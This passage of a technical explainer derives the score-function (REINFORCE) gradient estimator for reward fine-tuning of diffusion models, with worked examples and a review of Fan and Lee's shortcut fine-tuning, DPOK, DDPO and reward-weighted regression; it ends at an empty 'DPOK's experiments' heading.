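# Score-function gradient estimators for fine-tuning diffusion models on rewards

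## What problem does the score-function estimator solve?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data, such as images, by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion turn a user's prompt into a picture in a few dozen of these denoising steps. Developers first train such a model to imitate a very large collection of captioned images. This makes it generally competent, but most users want a picture that matches their prompt, with the right words on a shop sign, for example, and not just one that resembles the training images. Reward fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further to raise the expected value of a reward, a number that a program computes from the finished image.

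The score-function estimator is one way to find which change to the network's weights would raise that expected reward. It uses sampled images, their rewards, and the probabilities of the random steps that produced them, without differentiating the reward. The method is decades old and is also called REINFORCE or the likelihood-ratio method. Two groups independently brought it to large text-to-image models in 2023. Fan, Watkins and colleagues did so in *DPOK*, and Black, Janner and colleagues did so in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, whose algorithm is called DDPO.

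### How a diffusion model makes an image

The standard construction is the one that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) gave in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Its forward process takes a real image $x_0$ and adds Gaussian noise in $T$ small steps until $x_T$ is, for practical purposes, pure noise. No learning happens here, and there is a shortcut to any step:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I),$$

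where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$.

The reverse process is the generator. It begins with a random draw $x_T \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$ and then takes $T$ random steps, each of them Gaussian:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = \mathcal N\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, t, c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $c$ for the prompt, and $t$ counts down from $T$ to 1. Only the mean depends on the weights, since the variance $\sigma_t^2$ is fixed in advance for each step. The sequence $x_T, \dots, x_0$ is a denoising trajectory.

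In practice the network does not output the mean. Training takes an image, picks a random $t$, adds noise $\epsilon$ by the shortcut above, and has the network guess the noise from the noisy image. The loss is the squared error of the guess:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb E\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2 .$$

Given a guess of the noise, the mean of the next step is a matter of arithmetic. With $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$,

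$$\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right).$$

This simple loss is a reweighted form of a bound on the likelihood of the training data. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, Ho and colleagues got slightly better likelihoods from the unaltered bound but far better pictures from the simple loss. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images, was 3.17 with the simple loss and 13.51 with the bound (lower is better). Likelihood was a poor proxy for picture quality from the beginning, which is part of the case for optimising something else.

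Most text-to-image models denoise compressed images rather than pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach, called latent diffusion. A separate autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller array, the diffusion model works on those arrays, and a decoder turns the last one into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion's first versions represent a 512 × 512 colour picture as a 64 × 64 × 4 array, which has 48 times fewer numbers. DPOK and DDPO both fine-tune latent diffusion models, so $x_t$ is a latent image. It is simplest to count the decoder as part of the reward, so that $r(x_0, c)$ decodes $x_0$ and then scores the picture.

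Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* that a trained noise predictor can be used, without retraining, in a family of samplers whose randomness is set by a parameter $\eta$. The sampler adds fresh noise at $\eta = 1$, as in the reverse process above, and adds none at $\eta = 0$, the setting called DDIM, so the starting noise $x_T$ determines the entire image. DDIM is much better when there are few steps: with ten steps on CIFAR-10, it reached an FID of 13.36, against 41.07 for the random sampler. With a thousand steps the two were close, at 4.04 and 4.73.

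Deterministic samplers are awkward for reward fine-tuning because the score-function estimator uses the probability density of each random step, and a deterministic step has no density to differentiate. The one remaining random draw, $x_T$, does not depend on $\theta$. The estimator therefore needs a sampler with some noise in its steps, but that noise reduces sample quality on short schedules.

Most of the experiments use two standard techniques, classifier-free guidance and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Classifier-free guidance runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and combines the two outputs as $w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, with $w$ above 1, to push the image towards the prompt. LoRA saves memory by freezing the pretrained weight matrices and training only a small low-rank correction to them.

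### The objective and its difficulty

Reward fine-tuning maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb E_{c \sim p(c),\ x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0\mid c)}\big[\,r(x_0, c)\,\big],$$

the average reward over prompts from some chosen set and over the images that the current model makes for them.

The weights $\theta$ affect $J$ only by changing which images the model generates, because the reward of a finished image does not contain $\theta$. Ordinary training averages a loss over a fixed dataset, and that loss contains the weights, so we can differentiate it example by example. Here, if we hold a batch of images fixed and differentiate their average reward with respect to $\theta$, we get zero.

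Could one write down the density $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ and differentiate that? It is an integral over every trajectory that might have ended in $x_0$:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}.$$

Each factor is a plain Gaussian, but a neural network supplies the means, and the integral has no known closed form, as Fan and colleagues point out. (The individual steps remain tractable, and both DPOK and DDPO work with those.)

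The other obvious route is to use the chain rule to differentiate the reward with respect to the image, then the image with respect to the weights. That requires a reward with a useful gradient, which many rewards lack. Black and colleagues trained one model to make images with small JPEG files and another to make images with large ones. They picked file size because captions hardly ever mention it, so it can't be requested in a prompt. JPEG compression rounds its coefficients and the file size is a whole number of bytes, so a tiny change to the pixels usually leaves the reward unchanged, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. In another of their experiments, a vision-language model, LLaVA, writes a description of the image, and the reward is the semantic similarity between that description and the prompt. Because the description consists of discrete words, ordinary differentiation can't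 carry a gradient from the reward back to the pixels.

The following rewards appear in multiple papers. CLIP, which appears twice, is a network that maps images and text into a common space so that a program can compare them.

| Reward | What it computes | Usable image gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | A prediction of how people would rate the image for its prompt, from a model trained on a large set of human assessments | Yes |
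| LAION aesthetic predictor | A prediction of how people would rate the image's looks, from a linear model on CLIP features trained on 176,000 human ratings | Yes |
| PickScore | A prediction of which image users would prefer for a prompt, from a CLIP-type model trained on users' choices between pairs | Yes |
| GenEval | A check, by object detector, for the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt | No, the result is pass or fail |
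| OCR accuracy | The match between the text that a recognition program reads in the image and the text that the prompt requested | No, it compares strings |

### The log-derivative identity

The score-function estimator gets round the misplaced weights with one line of calculus. For a density $p_\theta(x)$ and a reward $r(x)$ that does not itself contain $\theta$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb E[r(x)] &= \nabla_\theta \int r(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,dx = \int r(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)\,dx \\
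&= \int r(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\,dx \\
&= \mathbb E\big[\,r(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\,\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line uses $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. The third line is again an expectation under $p_\theta$, so we can estimate it by drawing samples from the model, multiplying each sample's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. Each sample moves the weights in the direction that would make that sample more likely, scaled by its reward. The estimator needs only the reward's value, so the reward function can be discontinuous or a black box.

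The first line exchanges a derivative and an integral, which requires a condition. In their survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) require that $p_\theta$ be continuously differentiable in $\theta$, that $r\,p_\theta$ be integrable and differentiable, and that some integrable function of $x$ bound the size of $r(x)\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)$ for all $\theta$ at once. The last requirement is stricter than necessary, since a bound that holds for $\theta$ near its current value is enough. Even a Gaussian with an unknown mean and the reward $r(x) = x$ would fail the stricter version. Fan and colleagues require only continuity in $\theta$, which is strictly not enough over an unbounded space. These conditions are unlikely to be a problem for a diffusion model with noisy steps, since Gaussian densities are smooth in their means and rewards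 on images with a limited pixel range are normally bounded.

The condition does matter for some other distributions. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a uniform distribution between 0 and $\theta$ with $r(x) = x$. The expected reward is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $1/2$, but the estimator's average is $-1/2$. The estimator fails because the distribution has an edge, which a Gaussian does not, and the log-probability inside the interval does not account for how that edge moves with $\theta$.

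### One step, worked through

Take a single number $x \sim \mathcal N(\theta, 1)$ with reward $r(x) = x$. The expected reward is $\theta$ and its gradient is 1. The log-density is $-(x-\theta)^2/2$ plus a constant, with derivative $x - \theta$, so one sample yields the estimate

$$x\,(x-\theta) = \theta\epsilon + \epsilon^2, \qquad \text{where } x = \theta + \epsilon,\ \ \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,1).$$

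The first term averages to 0 and the second to 1, so the estimator is right on average, but any one sample can be badly off. If $\theta = 10$ and $\epsilon = -1$, the estimate is $-9$, which has the wrong sign. The variance is $\theta^2 + 2$, so at $\theta = 10$ it takes about 10,000 samples to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

The pathwise gradient starts from the same substitution but differentiates the reward itself. The reward is $\theta + \epsilon$, and its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is 1 for every sample, so the estimator has zero variance.

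If the reward is instead a step function, equal to 1 when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, the true gradient at $\theta = 0$ is about 0.40, the height of the normal curve at its centre. The step is flat on either side of 0, so the pathwise method returns 0 for every sample. That estimate again has no variance, but it is wrong. The score-function estimate, $r(x)(x-\theta)$, still averages to 0.40. GenEval and OCR accuracy are also stepped rewards.

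The pathwise method can have higher variance than the score-function estimator even when the reward is smooth. For Gaussian $x$ and the function $\exp(-kx^2)$, Mohamed and colleagues found that the pathwise estimator's variance grows as $k$ increases and the peak sharpens, while the score-function estimator's variance can fall. For a diffusion model, the pathwise method also requires differentiating back through the chain of denoising steps. Fan and colleagues avoided this because it uses a lot of memory and may be numerically unstable.

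### Two meanings of "score"

The score-function estimator is named after the score in statistics, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$, which is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Diffusion research uses "score" for a different gradient, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which is taken with respect to the image and gives the direction in which to alter a noisy image to make it more probable. Calling this gradient the "data score" helps avoid confusion. A diffusion model learns the data score as a by-product of predicting noise, since $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ approximates the data score of the noisy images at step $t$.

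In the one-number example the two are $x-\theta$ and $\theta-x$, the same quantity with opposite signs, which cannot have helped. In Stable Diffusion's first versions they are hard to mistake for each other: the data score has 16,384 entries, one for each number in the latent image, while the parameter gradient has some 860 million, one for each weight of the denoising network. Both occur in the same fine-tuning run. The network's output is a rescaled data score, and the estimator differentiates the log-probability of the resulting step with respect to the weights. (An "aesthetic score" is neither of these, just a reward.)

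### Where the estimator came from

According to Mohamed and colleagues, several groups derived the estimator separately in the 1960s, one of them while designing stable nuclear reactors. Operations researchers returned to it in the 1980s to study queues and other discrete-event systems, and the names "score function" and "likelihood ratio" date from that work. Williams (1992) brought it to neural networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. He called it REINFORCE, an acronym for its update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability, and the offset, now usually called a baseline, is subtracted from the reward. Williams proved that, with a single constant learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient of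 the expected reward.

He also considered a network that acts over several time steps and receives one reward at the end. In this case, the update multiplies that reward by the sum of the log-probability gradients from all the steps. A denoising trajectory has the same form, with $T$ random steps and a single reward for the finished image.

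## How is the reward gradient computed over a whole denoising chain?

Williams's update for a network that acts over several time steps applies to a diffusion model almost unchanged. The log-derivative identity works on trajectories as well as on single samples, and the density of a denoising trajectory has a closed form, unlike the density of the finished image. Fan and colleagues prove the resulting formula as a lemma in DPOK. Black and colleagues use the same estimator and call it DDPO$_{\text{SF}}$, for "score function".

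### From images to trajectories

Fix a prompt $c$ and write $x_{0:T}$ for the whole trajectory $x_T, \dots, x_0$. The expected reward is an integral over images, and the density of each image is itself an integral over the trajectories that end there. Substituting one into the other gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E[r(x_0,c)] &= \int r(x_0,c)\,p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,dx_0 \\
&= \int r(x_0,c)\left(\int p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{1:T}\right)dx_0 \\
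&= \int r(x_0,c)\,p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{0:T}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is an expectation over trajectories. The reward depends only on where the trajectory ends, which makes no difference to the identity, since it holds for any function of the sample that does not contain $\theta$. Applying it to the joint density gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r(x_0,c)] = \mathbb E\big[\,r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,\big].$$

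The joint density is a product of the starting density and the $T$ step densities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c) = \log p(x_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c).$$

The starting noise does not depend on the weights, so the gradient of $\log p(x_T)$ is zero and the term drops out. The distribution of prompts does not contain $\theta$ either, which means that the average over prompts can go outside the gradient. The result is

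$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb E\left[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right],$$

where the expectation is over prompts and over trajectories that the current model generates. To estimate it, a program samples $N$ trajectories, computes the bracket for each one, and averages.

For any one trajectory, the sum in this formula differs from $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, the gradient that a direct approach would need. Many trajectories can end in the same image, and the gradient of the image's log-density is the average of the sum over all of them, weighted by each trajectory's probability given the image. Sampling a single trajectory replaces that average with one random draw. The estimator is still unbiased, but it has more variance than the intractable direct approach would.

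The derivation works for any sampler whose steps, Gaussian or not, have a probability that a program can compute and differentiate. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that the underlying identity covers discrete variables as well as continuous ones.

### Denoising as a decision process

Both DPOK and DDPO treat the denoising chain as a Markov decision process, reinforcement learning's standard model of an agent acting over time. At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which leads to a new state and possibly a reward. The agent draws its actions from a probability distribution called the policy. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

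| Part of the decision process | In the denoising chain |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A prompt $c$ from $p(c)$, with $t = T$ and $x_T \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$ |
| State | $(c, t, x_t)$ |
| Action | The next noisy image, $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$ |
| Transition | To $(c, t-1, x_{t-1})$, with certainty |
| Reward | $r(x_0, c)$ after the last action, and 0 after every other |

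*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still uses this form. Fan and colleagues count time upwards from the noise and leave the step number out of the state, which changes only the notation.

Denoising is an unusual decision process compared with those in robotics or games, because the action is the next noisy image and the environment does not change it. After the starting draw, all the randomness comes from the sampler, so the program can compute the exact probability density of every action. Each action is also very large, because it is an entire latent image.

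The main reason for splitting the generation into $T$ smaller decisions is that each has an exact Gaussian likelihood. If the whole generation were a single decision, with the prompt as the state and the finished image as the action, the policy would be $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$, whose likelihood is intractable. The split also makes other reinforcement learning methods available, since baselines, value functions and importance ratios are all defined in terms of states and actions.

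### What each step contributes

For a Gaussian step with a fixed variance, the log-density is

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

Let $J_\mu$ be the Jacobian of the mean with respect to the weights, the matrix whose entries are the derivative of each number in $\mu_\theta$ with respect to each weight. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the noise that the sampler drew at this step, so that $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t\epsilon_t$. (This is different from $\epsilon_\theta$, the network's guess at the noise already in the image.) Differentiating, with $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ held fixed, gives

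$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \frac{J_\mu^\top\,(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta)}{\sigma_t^2} = \frac{J_\mu^\top\,\epsilon_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Each denoising step draws random noise. If the finished image gets a high reward, the update moves the step's mean towards that noise, and a negative reward moves it away. The model therefore explores only through this noise. Fan and colleagues keep the variance constant and train only the mean, and they note that this gives them a random policy with no extra work.

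The noise at one step is independent of $x_t$ and has mean zero. If it has no effect on the reward, its term averages to zero over many trajectories. Averaging leaves only the covariance between the reward and the noise, which is how the estimator can find a useful direction without any derivative of the reward.

The same term looks slightly different when expressed through the network's actual output. Taking $\sigma_t^2 = 1-\alpha_t$, one of the two usual choices, and substituting the formula for the mean,

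$$\frac{J_\mu^\top\epsilon_t}{\sigma_t} = -\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}\;J_\epsilon^\top\,\epsilon_t,$$

where $J_\epsilon$ is the Jacobian of the noise prediction. The minus sign is there because the sampler subtracts the predicted noise. To move the mean towards a particular pattern, the network has to predict less of that pattern.

For the first versions of Stable Diffusion, $J_\mu$ would have 16,384 rows and about 860 million columns, and no program builds it. Backpropagation computes the product $J_\mu^\top\epsilon_t$ directly, in one backward pass through the network. With classifier-free guidance, $\mu_\theta$ is the mean computed from the guided combination of the two noise predictions, so the backward pass goes through both.

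### Why a step without noise breaks the formula

If $\sigma_t = 0$, then $x_{t-1}$ equals the mean $\mu_\theta$ and the expression $(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta)/\sigma_t^2$ becomes $0/0$. All of the step's probability is on a single point, so any change in the weights that shifts the mean leaves the old $x_{t-1}$ with zero probability.

Adding a tiny amount of noise makes the formula valid but not very useful. Take the one-number example again, with reward $r(x) = x$, but let the noise have standard deviation $\sigma$, so that $x = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$. The estimate is now

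$$\frac{(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon}{\sigma} = \frac{\theta\epsilon}{\sigma} + \epsilon^2.$$

The score-function estimate still averages 1, the correct gradient, but its variance is $\theta^2/\sigma^2 + 2$. At $\theta = 10$, reducing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 102 to 10,002.

This causes trouble in ordinary samplers as well as in DDIM. The other common choice of variance, $\sigma_t^2 = (1-\alpha_t)(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, is zero at $t = 1$ because $\bar\alpha_0 = 1$. Leaving the last term out of the sum would bias the estimate, because the finished image would still depend on the weights through a step that the sum does not cover.

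Hugging Face's DDPO sampler (2023) avoids this by making the last step aim for the lowest noise level in the schedule instead of a noise-free image. With Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, that leaves a little noise in the step. The same code generates images with $\eta = 0$ by default, but its log-probability calculation would then divide by zero, so the training program has to pass a different value. Sheng and colleagues describe the usual practice as training with noisy steps and then generating without them.

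### A two-step chain with numbers

Consider a "diffusion model" with $T = 2$, one-number images and a single weight $\theta$. The mean of each step is $\theta x_t$ and the noise has standard deviation 0.5:

$$x_1 = \theta x_2 + 0.5\,\epsilon_2, \qquad x_0 = \theta x_1 + 0.5\,\epsilon_1, \qquad x_2 \sim \mathcal N(0,1).$$

Let the reward be $x_0^2$, so that larger numbers of either sign are better, and let $\theta = 0.5$. The Jacobian of the mean $\theta x_t$ is just $x_t$, so each step contributes $x_t\epsilon_t/0.5$. Here are three possible trajectories:

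| $x_2$ | $\epsilon_2$ | $x_1$ | $\epsilon_1$ | $x_0$ | Reward | Term for $t=2$ | Term for $t=1$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the top row, the estimate is the reward times the sum of the two terms, $0.25 \times (4 - 1.5) = 0.625$. The three estimates average 0.875.

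The expected reward for this chain is exactly $\theta^4 + 0.25\,\theta^2 + 0.25$. Its derivative is $4\theta^3 + 0.5\,\theta$, which equals 0.75 at $\theta = 0.5$. The estimator's expected value is also 0.75, with 0.25 from the first denoising step ($t=2$) and 0.5 from the last. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sampled average of 0.875 would move $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.5875 and raise the expected reward from 0.375 to about 0.455.

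The average of the three estimates is so close to the true gradient because of the examples chosen. A single estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.9, five times the gradient itself, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 2,750 trajectories.

In the middle row, the estimate has the wrong sign. The first draw of noise took the state to zero and did not help produce the reward, which came entirely from the second draw, $\epsilon_1 = 2$. But at $x_1 = 0$ the mean is zero for any $\theta$, so the second step adds nothing to the gradient estimate, and the whole reward is used to reinforce the unhelpful first draw.

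### One update, and why it fits in memory

A single update has a sampling phase and a training phase:

```
SAMPLE, without tracking gradients
  for each of N images:
      draw a prompt c and starting noise x_T
      for t = T, ..., 1:
          x_{t-1} = mean(theta, x_t, t, c) + sigma_t * fresh noise
          store x_t, x_{t-1}, t
      R = r(x_0, c)

TRAIN
  g = 0
  for each stored image, and each of its steps t:
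      mu   = mean(theta, x_t, t, c)          # tracking gradients
      logp = -||x_{t-1} - mu||^2 / (2 sigma_t^2)
      g    = g + (R / N) * gradient of logp in theta
      free the memory used for this step

  theta = theta + learning_rate * g
  discard the samples and begin again
```

The training phase treats the stored $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ as data, as ordinary training treats photographs, because the identity takes the gradient of the density at a fixed point. This is easy to get wrong in code. If automatic differentiation could trace $x_{t-1}$ back to the mean that produced it, the difference $x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta$ would reduce to $\sigma_t\epsilon_t$, which does not contain the weights, and the gradient would be zero. Hugging Face's sampler prevents this by detaching $x_{t-1}$ from the computation graph before it evaluates the log-probability.

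Treating the states as data also saves memory. The gradient for step $t$ involves only one evaluation of the network, so the program can compute it, add it to a running total, and free the network's intermediate values before the next step. Computing a pathwise gradient requires backpropagating through the entire chain, so the program must either store the intermediate values of all $T$ evaluations or recompute them.

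The stored trajectory grows with $T$, but it is small. For a 50-step sampler and Stable Diffusion's latent images, it is 51 arrays of 16,384 numbers, or about 3.3 megabytes per image at four bytes per number. Black (2023) says that *ddpo-pytorch*, a rewrite of DDPO's original research code, can fine-tune Stable Diffusion with under 10 gigabytes of GPU memory when LoRA is enabled. LoRA accounts for part of this low memory use.

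Computing time still grows with $T$, because each update needs $T$ evaluations per image to sample and another $T$, with backward passes, to train. Hugging Face's *ddpo trainer* (2023) can be set to train on only a fraction of the steps. It shuffles each image's steps separately before picking them, so every step is equally likely to be included, and the expected gradient keeps its direction but becomes smaller.

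The trainer otherwise works like the loop above. It runs one backward pass for each stored step and updates the weights only after accumulating the gradients of all the chosen steps. It replaces the raw reward with a normalised advantage and the log-probability with a clipped importance ratio, which lets it use a batch more than once (Black and colleagues call this variant DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$).

Hugging Face's code also departs from the formula by averaging the log-density over the 16,384 numbers in a latent image instead of summing it. For the plain estimator, this only scales the gradient by a constant, which the choice of learning rate can offset. The change matters more for the importance ratios, because each one becomes the 16,384th root of the true ratio.

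### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers have described image generation as a series of decisions for about as long as diffusion models have existed. *Data Generation as Sequential Decision Making* (Bachman and Precup, 2015) treated a broad class of generative models as policies in a decision process that runs for a fixed number of steps, with the finished sample as the final state. This class included the first diffusion model, which Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had published the same year. Bachman and Precup showed that training this model amounts to a form of guided policy search, in which a policy learns to imitate a guide that has extra information. Here the guide is the noising process, and its extra information is the real image it starts from.

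Their experiments were mostly on filling in missing parts of small images, such as handwritten digits with a square cut out. They trained those models to give the true pixels a high likelihood, with no outside reward, and they backpropagated through the random draws instead of using the score-function estimator.

In *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning*, Fan and Lee (2023) trained a diffusion model by reinforcement learning, which to their knowledge no one had done before. They also regarded ordinary diffusion training as imitation, and wanted to know whether a model could do better without imitating. Their aim was to make sampling faster. A Gaussian step approximates the true reverse process well only when the step is small, so a model limited to ten steps can't follow the usual path accurately, but it might still reach the right set of images by another path.

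Their reward came from a critic, a second network like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to give different scores to generated and real images. For a critic $f$ from some permitted family, Fan and Lee measure the distance between the model's images and the real ones, whose distribution is $q_0$, as

$$\Phi(\theta) = \max_{f}\Big(\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_\theta}[f(x_0)] - \mathbb E_{x_0\sim q_0}[f(x_0)]\Big),$$

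and they train the diffusion model to make this distance small. The best critic $f^*$ changes whenever the weights change, which looks as if it should complicate the gradient. It doesn't, because $f^*$ is already at a maximum, and a small shift in it has no first-order effect on $\Phi$ (economists know this as the envelope theorem). What is left is the trajectory formula with the critic as the reward:

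$$\nabla_\theta\Phi = \mathbb E\left[f^*(x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\right].$$

Since $\Phi$ is a distance to be reduced, the reward proper is $-f^*(x_0)$.

Fan and Lee compared their score-function method with differentiating the critic, as GAN training does. The score-function method still works where the critic's gradient is zero, and it avoids the long backward pass. They expected it to have higher variance, so they subtracted a learned baseline to reduce it. On two-dimensional toy data, with the same constraint on the critic, the two methods converged along nearly the same curve. This is reassuring about the baseline, but it is weak evidence of how the variance behaves for images with thousands of dimensions.

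The results on small photographs were strong. This table reports FID, where lower is better, and every sampler uses ten steps except the one in the last row.

| Sampler | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, steps skipped | 34.76 | 36.69 |
| Best competing fast sampler (SN-DDPM) | 16.33 | 20.60 |
| Fan and Lee's fine-tuned model | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Pretrained model, 1,000 steps | 3.03 | 3.26 |

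The fine-tuned model, whose ten steps beat a thousand, was trained directly on a distance between generated and real images. The test used FID, which is another such distance, so it was close to what the training optimised.

The theorem covers only one update against a perfect critic, but on the photographs Fan and Lee alternated five updates of the critic with ten of the diffusion model. They tested the effect of making several model updates per round on handwritten digits. With a moderate limit on the size of the gradient, five updates per round brought the FID to 0.82, compared with 1.35 for a single update. With a very tight limit, five updates gave an FID of 1.46, worse than a single update.

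DPOK presents its lemma as a modification of this theorem, and Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee are authors of both papers. DPOK adds the prompt and replaces the critic with a fixed reward such as ImageReward. This shortens the proof, since a fixed reward does not change with the weights. But it also removes the critic's comparison of the model's images with real ones during training, so the model can drift away from realistic images as long as the reward keeps rising. DPOK therefore adds a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Black and colleagues published the same decision process and gradient in May 2023, the same month as DPOK.

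## What did DPOK and DDPO show, and where did they fail?

In 2023, DDPO and DPOK showed that the score-function estimator could raise a reward on a model as large as Stable Diffusion, using tens of thousands of generated images. Both beat simpler methods that retrain a model on its own best images. But training could raise the reward while making the pictures worse, and researchers are still working on that problem.

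### Reward-weighted regression

The simplest alternative to the score-function estimator keeps the ordinary diffusion loss. A program generates images, scores them, and trains on them as if they were photographs, with more weight on those that scored well. Black and colleagues call this reward-weighted regression (RWR), after an older method in reinforcement learning, and used it as their baseline. Its loss is essentially

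$$\mathbb E\Big[\,w(x_0,c)\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2\Big], \qquad w(x_0,c)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\lambda\, r(x_0,c)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weights favour high rewards and $Z$ normalises them. A simpler version keeps the top tenth of the images for each prompt and discards the rest.

RWR treats the whole generation as a single decision, with $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ as the policy. Maximising $\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ with these weights would approximately maximise the expected reward while keeping the new model close to the old one. But this log-likelihood is intractable, so RWR uses the diffusion loss, which is only a bound on the likelihood. RWR therefore makes two approximations, one in its weighting and one in its likelihood. DDPO uses the exact likelihood of each denoising step and needs neither approximation.

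### DDPO's experiments

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps, generating 256 images per iteration. DDPO$_{\text{SF}}$ made a single update from all 256, because its estimator needs fresh samples after every update. DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$, the version with importance ratios, split the images into four batches and made four updates. RWR used 10,000 images and 400 updates per round.

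| Task | Reward | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Compressibility | Minus the JPEG file size | 398 kinds of animal |
| Incompressibility | The JPEG file size | The same 398 |
| Aesthetic quality | LAION aesthetic predictor | 45 common animals |
| Prompt alignment | Similarity between the prompt and LLaVA's description of the image | The 45 animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes |

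*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* compared all the methods on the first three tasks. For the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO reached higher rewards than RWR on each one. DDPO$_{\text{IS}}$ did slightly better than DDPO$_{\text{SF}}$, probably because it took more optimisation steps.

DDPO also trained on fresher data than RWR, which could have explained its advantage. To check this, Black and colleagues varied how often RWR switched between generating images and training on them. Switching more often improved performance up to a point and then hurt it, and RWR did not match DDPO's final reward at any setting. This is good evidence that the multi-step formulation itself helps.

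Black and colleagues also compared DDPO with universal guidance, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses the aesthetic predictor's gradient to steer each image during sampling. Over 50 images for the prompt "wolf", the average aesthetic score was 5.95 for the base model, 6.14 with universal guidance, and 6.63 for DDPO after 20,000 reward queries. Universal guidance took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for the fine-tuned model. The comparison used only one prompt, and they later disclosed that their aesthetic scorer was not quite correct because of a problem involving floating-point formats and the CLIP encoder, so their aesthetic scores may not be comparable with other people's.

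The prompt-alignment task showed an advantage of training on many prompts together. The pretrained model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given almost no signal. The model improved on it because it was learning from easier prompts at the same time. The improvements also carried over to new animals and to a new activity, taking an exam. In the aesthetic task, the gains carried over very well to 38 unseen animals and less well to 50 everyday objects.

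### DPOK's experiments

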